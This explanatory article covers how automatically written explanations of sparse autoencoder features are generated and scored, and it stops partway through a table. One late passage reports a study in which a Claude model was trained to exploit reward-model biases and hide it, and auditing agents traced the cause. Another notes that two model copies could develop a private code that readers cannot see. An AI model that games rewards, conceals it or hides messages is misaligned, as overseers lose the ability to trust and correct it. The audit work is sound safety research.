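# Testing explanations of sparse autoencoder features with fuzzing, ablation and steering

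## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does an explanation of one claim?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into thousands or millions of parts, called features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal language or words of praise, and researchers have a second language model write a short explanation of each one. These explanations are guesses from examples, and some are wrong. Fuzzing checks whether another model, given only the explanation, can tell which words in a text activate the feature. Ablation and steering change the feature while the language model runs, to show how its output changes. An explanation can be right about which words activate a feature but wrong about how the feature affects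 the output, or the reverse.

### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every layer of the model reads from this vector and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Partway through the model, the vector at one token may carry information about grammar, topic, tone and the likely next word, all in the same few thousand numbers.

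*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that transforms each token's vector separately. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it and look for what they have in common, but often they share no clear theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

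The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once. Each concept then corresponds to a combination of neurons, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover these combinations.

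Let $x$ be the vector of the model's activity at one token and one place in the model, for instance the residual stream after a given layer. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $a$ with one entry per feature:

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of offsets, and $f$ is a function that leaves most entries at zero, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest. The entry $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at that token. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$:

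$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which the feature adds to the sum in proportion to its activation. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the same for every token. The reconstruction error $e$ is whatever the sum does not reproduce.

Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets and the directions to minimize the average of $\lVert e \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(a)$, where $\Omega$ is a penalty that grows as more features are active or their activations get larger, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Designs that fix the number of active features don't need the penalty. After training, very few features are active at a token. In the autoencoders studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), the number was below 60, even when the dictionary,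 the full set of features, held 131,000.

A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparse activity. Let the decoder directions be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, with no constant vector, and let $x = (1.3, 1.6)$. Activating only the third feature, at strength 2, gives $\hat{x} = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves an error of $(0.1, 0)$. Activating the first two features instead reproduces $x$ exactly but uses one more feature. Training favours one description or the other depending on how strongly it penalises feature activity.

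This objective has no term for meaning or for what later layers do with $x$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, points out that a low reconstruction error does not guarantee a unique dictionary, because different sets of directions can fit the same activity. One concept may split across several features. A specialised feature may also absorb a broader property, so that a feature for praise of food represents the positive tone of "delicious" while a general feature for praise stays at zero. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the information is missing. The size of an activation is also partly a convention, since doubling $d_i$ and halving $a_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

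### Whether features are the right unit

Much of the case for sparse autoencoders rests on the claim that neurons are a poor unit of analysis, which researchers now dispute. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still only a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, and methods like sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

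Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who helped propose the superposition account, goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argues that he and others misread the classic evidence. For example, a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, researchers who use a sparse autoencoder are studying a second model in place of the original, and they have no good reason to do so if the original is already legible.

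He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. It isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that his earlier project at OpenAI judged interpretable in 2023, because the model and the tools both changed. The closer comparison, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in that project. He now says about 70% of them have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and is "not a significant update to the big picture", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

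Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November and reports that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Its sparsity figures come from one model, in which keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts active at each token raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons, which leaves more to explain.

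None of this settles which unit to use. Explanations still need checking, because Tigges and colleagues write descriptions of neurons too and have to test them.

### What an explanation claims

Labeling a dictionary of a million features at one minute each would take a person about eight working years, so researchers automate the work. The basic method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. They showed GPT-4 excerpts on which a neuron of GPT-2 XL was active, together with the activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most scores were poor, and Feldhus and Kopf note that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that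 reached 0.8.

Later researchers applied the scheme to sparse autoencoder features and kept its three roles. The subject model is the one whose features need explaining. An explainer writes the explanation, and a scorer uses it to make predictions that researchers can grade. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their pipeline at $200 per million features explained, so writing explanations is no longer the bottleneck.

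Explanations of this kind are input-side, meaning they describe which texts or tokens activate the feature. An output-side explanation describes what the feature makes the subject model more or less likely to write. One kind can be easier to find than the other. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that, when active, makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but that has no simple description in terms of its inputs. A scorer given the explanation picked out the texts that activate the feature with an accuracy, called the detection score, of only 0.6. An input-side explanation is still possible: the feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation. But to recognise those places, a scorer must redo much of the subject model's computation up to layer 32, while the effect on the output is easy to see.

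A short label usually leaves open which side it describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three things that someone might mean by labelling a feature "positive sentiment". The feature may predict sentiment, with high activation on positive texts and low activation on negative ones. It may steer sentiment, so that raising its activation makes the model's text more positive. Or the unedited model may itself use the feature to judge sentiment, for example when it classifies a review as positive. The table adapts their grading of evidence to these three claims.

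| Claim about the feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts sentiment | A correlation in the texts used to find it | Good predictions on new texts, against a relevant baseline | The predictions hold on other kinds of text, and checks rule out confounding and data leakage |
| It can steer sentiment | A few chosen examples of changed output | Better control than a baseline, with other abilities measured | Comparison with equally well-tuned alternatives, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |
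| The model's own decision runs through it | The feature is active alongside the decision, or edits without controls change it | A targeted edit has the predicted effect on the decision | Controlled changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes through the model |

The wording of the label needs its own test. The test should include hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating examples but lack the property the label states. For example, "positive sentiment" and "words of praise" fit ordinary film reviews about equally well, but "Not good at all" contains a word of praise without expressing positive sentiment. If the feature is active on "good" in that phrase, "words of praise" is the better explanation.

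How useful steering appears can depend on the baseline. In an experiment included in the survey, Li and colleagues (2026) amplified a group of sentiment-related features in Gemma 2 2B and had the model classify film reviews under four prompts. Amplification raised the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, out of 100) from 45.3 to 82.5 with the worst prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with the best. Both results support the claim that these features can push the model's answers in a useful direction, but someone who saw only the first would badly overrate what amplification adds to a decent prompt.

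The first claim differs from the third as correlation differs from causation, and the difference is large here because a model can hold information at a token that its later layers never use for the decision in question. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a numerical example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024), that can be adapted to sentiment. Suppose the model's activity has three coordinates. A positive review produces $h_A = (2,0,1)$ and a negative one produces $h_B = (0,0,0)$. The later layers compute the verdict as $g(h) = h_2 + h_3$, which is 1 for the positive review and 0 for the negative.

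A feature that reads the first coordinate has an activation of 2 on the positive review and 0 on the negative one, so it predicts sentiment perfectly, and "positive sentiment" is a fair input-side explanation. Setting the feature to zero on the positive review changes the activity to $(0,0,1)$, but the verdict is still 1 because the model's decision depends only on the third coordinate. Comparing activations with texts, as fuzzing does, would not reveal this, however many texts were used.

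Interventions don't always catch the error. Suppose a feature both reads and writes along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Its activation is $\sqrt{2}$ on the positive review and 0 on the negative, so it also predicts perfectly. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,v$ to the negative review gives $(1,1,0)$, and the verdict flips to 1. Removing the feature from the positive review gives $(1,-1,1)$, and the verdict drops to 0. Steering and ablation therefore both seem to confirm the explanation. But in the unedited model, the third coordinate carries the whole difference in verdict between the two reviews. The edits act through the second coordinate, which is 0 for both reviews before the edits.

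Testing the two halves of $v$ separately shows the mismatch. Changing the first coordinate has no effect, while changing the second affects the verdict, but the second never varies between these reviews on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that trained autoencoders generally behave this way.

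## How does a language model write an explanation for a feature?

In the standard method, the explainer reads text excerpts with the feature's active tokens marked and writes down what they have in common. It isn't given the feature's decoder direction or its effect on the subject model, so it produces an input-side explanation. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for this and varied its parts to find out which ones matter.

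### From activations to a sentence

The pipeline starts by running the subject model over 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training dataset, in windows of 256 tokens, and recording where each feature is active. That is not much text for an autoencoder with many features. In the autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in a layer were active fewer than 200 times, and 15% were never active, so there were no examples to explain them from. The short windows are part of the cause. With windows of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% were never active. The choice of text also matters. On the Pile, a dataset closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active, even with 256-token windows.

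For each feature, the explainer (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) receives 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets enclose the active tokens, and a list of their activations follows. The prompt also contains worked examples in the same format, one of which begins:

```
and he was <<over the moon>> to find
Activations: ("over", 5), (" the", 6), (" moon", 9)
```

The marked phrases in two more excerpts are "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The instructions require one concise description of the shared pattern, with no list of alternative explanations. They allow the explainer to ignore uninformative excerpts.

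The worked example also shows a weakness of the method. Its three excerpts support "common idioms" just as well as "common idioms in positive text". Checking whether the feature is active on "kicked the bucket" would distinguish these explanations, but the explainer can't do this because it receives only excerpts that activate the feature.

In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the pipeline, described the two resulting errors using a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop".

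The excerpts given to the explainer are also only 32 tokens long, while the subject model computes each activation with up to 256 tokens of context. If a feature is active because of something 100 tokens earlier, the cause lies outside the excerpt. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to explain such features badly and leave them to future work.

### Which examples the explainer sees

A feature may be active on thousands of tokens, so researchers have to choose which 40 excerpts to show the model. They can take the ones with the highest activations, where the pattern should be clearest, or they can sample from the whole range, either at random or in equal numbers from each tenth of the activation distribution.

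Paulo and colleagues compared these ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features. Explanations written from the top examples had a median fuzzing accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for random sampling and 0.77 for equal sampling from each tenth (guessing gives 0.5). Explanations from the top examples were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activate it weakly.

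Top examples can mislead the explainer, as they did for a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. Given only the top examples, the explainer described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it described words for separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, together with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the narrower one scored 0.80 and 0.74. The inclusion of "Buffy" suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling, which would be hard to guess from excerpts about chemical buffers and data buffers.

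For a feature in layer 32, by contrast, the top examples led to the better explanation. Given those examples, the explainer described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from the whole range, it described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that weak activations, as EleutherAI had noticed, tend to be less related to what the feature mainly represents. When the sample contains enough of them, the explainer describes the grammar around the food instead of the food itself.

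Explanations written from examples across the whole range scored better on average partly because of how the researchers tested them. The test texts, like the examples, came in equal numbers from each tenth of the distribution, so these explanations were tested on the kind of text they were written from. A test on strong activations alone would have hidden the weakness of explanations written from the top examples. Which test is fairer depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants to know what a feature means when it is strongly active may prefer the narrower explanation, but predicting every activation requires the broader one.

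No single sampling rule would have produced the better explanation for both features. Writing an explanation takes little compute, so a researcher can have the model write one from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores higher. The researcher then needs to score it again on new texts, because picking the higher of two noisy scores favours explanations that scored well by luck.

### What else changes the result

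Most other choices made little difference. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores for several variations on the standard recipe, all with the larger Gemma autoencoder. The last column shows the range containing the middle half of the features' scores.

| How the explanation was produced | Median fuzzing score | Middle half of features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: Llama 70B, 40 examples with activations | 0.76 | 0.67–0.86 |
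| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.62–0.85 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.66–0.85 |
| No activations listed | 0.75 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Llama 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.68–0.84 |
| Human author | 0.75 | 0.66–0.85 |
| An unrelated explanation | 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 |

Chain of thought means that the explainer writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this pipeline, it first lists some of the marked words, then looks for what the texts have in common, and then writes an explanation. EleutherAI found in earlier experiments that this led models to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. Chain of thought neither helped nor hurt the later scores, but the extra text makes generation much slower.

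Using Llama 70B instead of Llama 8B as the explainer raises the median by 0.06, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, raises it no further. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's result. Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also date from 2024, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence about current explainers.

Human authors did no better than the models on fuzzing, at least for the 100 features they explained. But their median simulation score, the correlation between predicted and real activations, was 0.36, against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B. People may therefore include details that help predict the strength of an activation but don't help a scorer judge marked tokens.

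Scores vary much more between features than between recipes. Under the standard recipe, a feature at the 25th percentile scores 0.67 and one at the 75th scores 0.86, a larger gap than any change of recipe produces. A low score can mean that the explainer missed a simple pattern or that the feature has none. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that when every test relies on a written explanation, researchers can't easily separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature.

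The pipeline's price of $200 per million features is for an open model such as Llama. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that a million explanations would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 960 prompt tokens and 30 output tokens per explanation. It estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

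### Revising explanations against counterexamples

Each explanation takes so few resources to generate that an explainer can make several attempts. EleutherAI had already suggested showing the explainer its earlier explanations, their scores and new examples, then letting it try again. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) developed a method of this kind in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and tend not to account for features with several meanings.

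One remedy for overly broad explanations is to look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Random text rarely exposes a broad explanation, because most of it has nothing to do with the feature. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only in some contexts, but the draft explanation is "the word 'stop'". A random sentence about tax law fits neither the draft nor the correct explanation, so it can't be used to distinguish them. "We waited at the bus stop" fits the draft but doesn't activate the feature, which gives the explainer a reason to add the missing condition. Ma and colleagues revise explanations iteratively and organise the revisions as a tree, so the explainer can pursue more than one revision of the same draft.

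Ma and colleagues also replace the single free sentence with a structured format made of components. Under the standard prompt, the explainer has to give one pattern and cannot give a list. This can be awkward for a case like the buffer feature, because barriers and a television character have no useful description in common, so the explainer has to be vague or leave one out. With separate components, it can state both, and a researcher can test each one alone. Ma and colleagues report that the format and the tree-based method both improve explanations, and that their close negatives expose biases in existing methods.

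A fully structured language goes further and builds the explanation from fixed parts, such as one for an exact word, one for any word on a topic and one for the required context. The "stop" feature would become the exact word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". This makes the conditions explicit, and two explainers that find the same pattern will write nearly the same explanation. But a feature for sarcasm or flawed reasoning can't be defined by a list of words, so the language must also allow free descriptions, which brings back the ambiguity.

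Counterexamples can also test labels that people have already accepted. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing texts with and without reasoning. But reasoning tends to come with recognisable cue words, so a feature that responds only to those words would pass the comparison. The paper's simplified mathematical analysis suggests that training can produce features like this, because the penalty on activity can favour a stable, simple cue over the varied content of the reasoning itself. To test for them, the researchers insert tokens into text and use a language model to help search for counterexamples.

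### Explanations without example texts

These methods all need text that activates the feature. According to Paulo and colleagues, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) avoid this by asking the subject model what a placeholder word means and inserting the feature into the model's activations at that word. The model then continues the text as if the feature were the word's meaning.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a model to write explanations. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activity and fine-tune the later layers to produce an explanation. The trained model can also explain features that were not in its training data, including features from separately trained dictionaries and, with a small added component, from other language models. This could help with the features that never activate in 10 million tokens, since a decoder direction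 exists whether or not any text in the sample activates the feature. However, the explanation comes without excerpts for a reader to compare it with.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders dispense with features as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, put the whole activity vector at one token into words. A copy of the subject model, called the verbalizer, receives the vector $x$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the original vector. Training minimizes the average error

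$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert x - R(z)\rVert^2$$

This is the same kind of reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder minimizes, but here the reconstructor produces the vector from a paragraph of text. The reconstructor learns through ordinary regression, while reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that lead to good reconstructions. After training, the error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average vector.

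This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the output became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a KL divergence penalty to keep the verbalizer close to ordinary language. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

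An explanation can contain false claims even when it gives a good reconstruction. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. False claims about the text were common, and training did not make them less so. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test can't identify individual false claims. A reader can check claims about the model's input text against the text itself, but claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to verify.

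The researchers edited explanations and measured what changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation of its activity at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activity. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in garbled sentences. Replacing the original vector with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect in this model.

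The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting vector made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not say which number to give. Small changes to the prompt alter Claude's behaviour in this setting, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

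They also compared natural language autoencoders with sparse autoencoders in an audit. For an earlier study, Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then had to find the root cause of this behavior. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find it without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any configuration. The sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. The comparison slightly favored the natural language autoencoder. Both tools were trained on generic text, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and so retained what that model had learned from the documents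 describing those biases.

The two kinds of explanation also differ in scope. A feature's explanation is about 30 tokens long, costs a fraction of a cent, and applies to every text in which the feature is active, so a scorer can use it to make predictions about new text. A natural language autoencoder writes several hundred tokens about a single vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each explanation also concerns only one moment in one text, so it doesn't provide the rule that fuzzing needs for predicting activations on other tokens.

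## How does fuzzing score an explanation?

Fuzzing tests an explanation with a series of yes-or-no questions. Researchers take texts in which they have recorded a feature's activations, mark some of the tokens, and ask a scorer whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In some texts the marked tokens activate the feature, and in others they don't. If the explanation is accurate, a capable scorer should accept the correct markings and reject the wrong ones.

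The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program random or malformed inputs to find the ones that break it. EleutherAI borrowed the term in July 2024 because wrongly placed marks can similarly expose particular weaknesses in an explanation.

### Five texts at a time

In their 2025 version of fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that don't. The scorer receives the explanation and five texts in shuffled order, with double angle brackets around the marked tokens. According to the instructions, all, some or none of the five may be marked correctly. The scorer answers with a list of five ones and zeros, which a program compares with the recorded activations. The next five texts go in a new prompt.

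The prompt also contains worked examples, one of which uses an explanation about American football positions, specifically the tight end. In the sample answer, a sentence with marks around "tight end" is correct, and one about line coaches with marks around "about" and "men" is incorrect. A third sentence, with marks around "defensive" (from "defensive end") and "to the", is also incorrect. "Defensive" fits the explanation, but "to the" doesn't. The instructions count a text as correct only if every marked token represents the feature, so the scorer has to check all the marks.

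### Where the wrong marks go

The test's difficulty depends mostly on how researchers make the wrong markings. In July 2024, EleutherAI took seven texts that activate the feature from each tenth of the distribution. It marked five of them correctly and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two, using as many marks per text as the correctly marked texts had on average. This gave 50 correctly marked texts and 20 incorrectly marked ones. Since every text activated the feature, the scorer couldn't answer by checking whether the text was on the right topic. For example, it had to reject marks around "had his" in a sentence about a tight end.

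Paulo and colleagues put the wrong marks in texts that don't activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations, does the same and describes the wrong marks as random tokens, highlighted in the same proportion as in the activating texts. For the football explanation, a scorer might see a sentence about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer can reject that sentence without looking at the marks, because nothing in it is about football.

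The later test is therefore easier, and it partly measures something different, because an explanation's score now depends on identifying the right kind of text as well as the right tokens. When EleutherAI inspected individual features in 2024, it found that its scorer did well on correct markings but badly on wrong ones, and it suspected that the task was too hard for the model. Fuzzing scores from 2024 and 2025 are not on the same scale, even if they come from the same research group and have the same name.

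The code has continued to change. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the guide to its delphi library, says that the scripts for the 2025 paper are in a separate legacy branch and that the main branch may work differently. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a recent version of delphi and the older copy that Neuronpedia runs. Both put the wrong marks in non-activating texts, but the positions vary less than the word "random" suggests. Delphi always marks the same position. Neuronpedia's copy appears to restart its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in text after text.

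### From answers to a score

The usual fuzzing score is balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of correctly marked texts, and $TP$ is how many of them the scorer accepts. $N$ is the number of incorrectly marked texts, and $TN$ is how many of them it rejects. If a scorer accepts 88 of 100 correctly marked texts and rejects 64 of 100 incorrectly marked ones, the score is $(0.88 + 0.64)/2 = 0.76$.

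Averaging the two rates matters when the groups differ in size. In the July 2024 test, a scorer that accepted every text would have been right on 50 of 70, an ordinary accuracy of 0.71, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as guessing. With 100 texts of each kind, ordinary and balanced accuracy are equal.

A single score doesn't show which kind of mistake the scorer made, so a researcher who wants to improve an explanation also needs to know how often the scorer accepted activating cases and how often it rejected non-activating ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used fuzzing and detection on features of Llama 3.2 1B that are active mainly in one language. The median fuzzing score was also 0.76. But across the two tests, the scorer recognised on average only 64% of the activating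 cases, and 85% of the cases it accepted were correct. If the two kinds of text were equally common, it must have rejected about 89% of the non-activating cases. These explanations were therefore mostly too narrow, whereas the one in the invented example was too broad.

The score of a single feature is also noisy. If the answers were independent, the invented score of 0.76 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a repeat with new texts could easily give 0.72 or 0.80. With the 50 correct and 20 wrong markings used in 2024, the standard error would be about 0.06. Chen describes stored runs on Neuronpedia with 20 activating texts and only five others, although the site's description gives 100 of each. With five wrong markings, changing the answer for one of them moves the score by 0.1.

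An explanation's score also depends on which model does the scoring. When Paulo and colleagues scored explanations with fuzzing, the median score was 0.76 with both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B. A weak scorer can therefore make a good explanation look worse than it is.

### How a broad or narrow explanation loses points

Suppose the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has activating texts that are half "don't stop" and half "won't stop". A scorer given the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" accepts the correct markings in the "don't stop" texts and rejects those in the "won't stop" texts. It accepts half of the correct markings and rejects all the wrong ones, so the explanation scores 0.75.

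The broad explanation "the word 'stop'" makes the scorer accept every correct marking. It loses points only when a wrong mark falls on a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature, as in "bus stop". If half of the wrong markings were like this, the broad explanation would also score 0.75. But few random texts contain "stop", and a random mark is unlikely to land on it. In practice, the broad explanation would score close to 1 even though it wrongly predicts that the feature activates on "bus stop". The 2024 version has nearly the same problem, because a text containing "don't stop" seldom has a second, inactive "stop".

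Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of random non-activating texts, and EleutherAI had already proposed harder wrong markings in 2024. Its ideas included replacing the active tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature and having a language model rewrite the surrounding context. Delphi now has an optional setting that searches for non-activating texts similar in meaning to the activating ones. For the "stop" feature, this search might well find sentences about stopping, which would count against the broad explanation. The setting would also lower the scores of many other explanations, so results with and without it aren't comparable.

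### Detection and simulation

Detection uses the same explanation but removes the marks, and the scorer judges whether each text activates the feature anywhere. Detection penalizes errors about the active word less than fuzzing does, because an explanation can still score well by describing the right kind of text. Errors about context matter more, since no marks point the scorer to the relevant word.

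The explanation of one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. In one activating text, the active tokens are "is needed", in a sentence about the software Magento. The scorer correctly identified them as a linking verb when they were marked, but wrongly classified the feature as inactive when the text had no marks. It also wrongly classified the feature as active in a sentence that ends "is better in the long run".

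Verbs like "is" appear in most English prose, so in detection the explanation gives a scorer almost no way to separate activating sentences from the rest. The marks in fuzzing make this much easier, because they fall on linking verbs in the activating texts and mostly on other words elsewhere. The high fuzzing score is evidence that the explanation describes the right kind of token, and the low detection score is evidence that it omits the condition under which those tokens activate the feature.

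Simulation, the method that Bills and colleagues used for neurons, requires more detail than either. With $\hat{a}_t$ as the predicted activation at token $t$ and $a_t$ as the real one, the score is their Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A bar marks an average over all tokens. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the score, so the scorer has to get the relative pattern right but not the units.

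The explanation of another feature from layer 8 is about URLs with query parameters, the part of a web address that requests specific data. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer saw marks either on part of a link or on something that was most likely not a link, and the explanation was enough to tell these apart. In simulation, the scorer had to predict which parts of the link activate the feature, and the explanation doesn't contain that information.

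This can lower the correlation sharply. Suppose a text of 100 tokens contains a 20-token link, and the feature is active on just one of the link's tokens. A scorer that predicts equal activation on all 20 link tokens and none elsewhere has found the right part of the text, but the correlation is only 0.20. The 0.97 score is more informative for a researcher who needs to know that the feature is about links, though the explanation gives little information about what the feature does inside a link.

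Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no test is usually better for sparse autoencoder features. A feature is inactive on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero values. Predicting the average active value wherever the feature should be active, and zero elsewhere, would capture most of that variation. They also criticise the usual practice of running simulation on a mix of the most strongly activating texts and random ones. This mix reduces noise with little compute but overrepresents the strongest activations.

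### Agreement with other scores and with people

To compare the methods, Paulo and colleagues used each one to score the same 800 explanations, which came from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 texts in total, with at least five texts per explanation. The raters used a four-point scale, from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations.

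| Score | With fuzzing | With detection | With simulation | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
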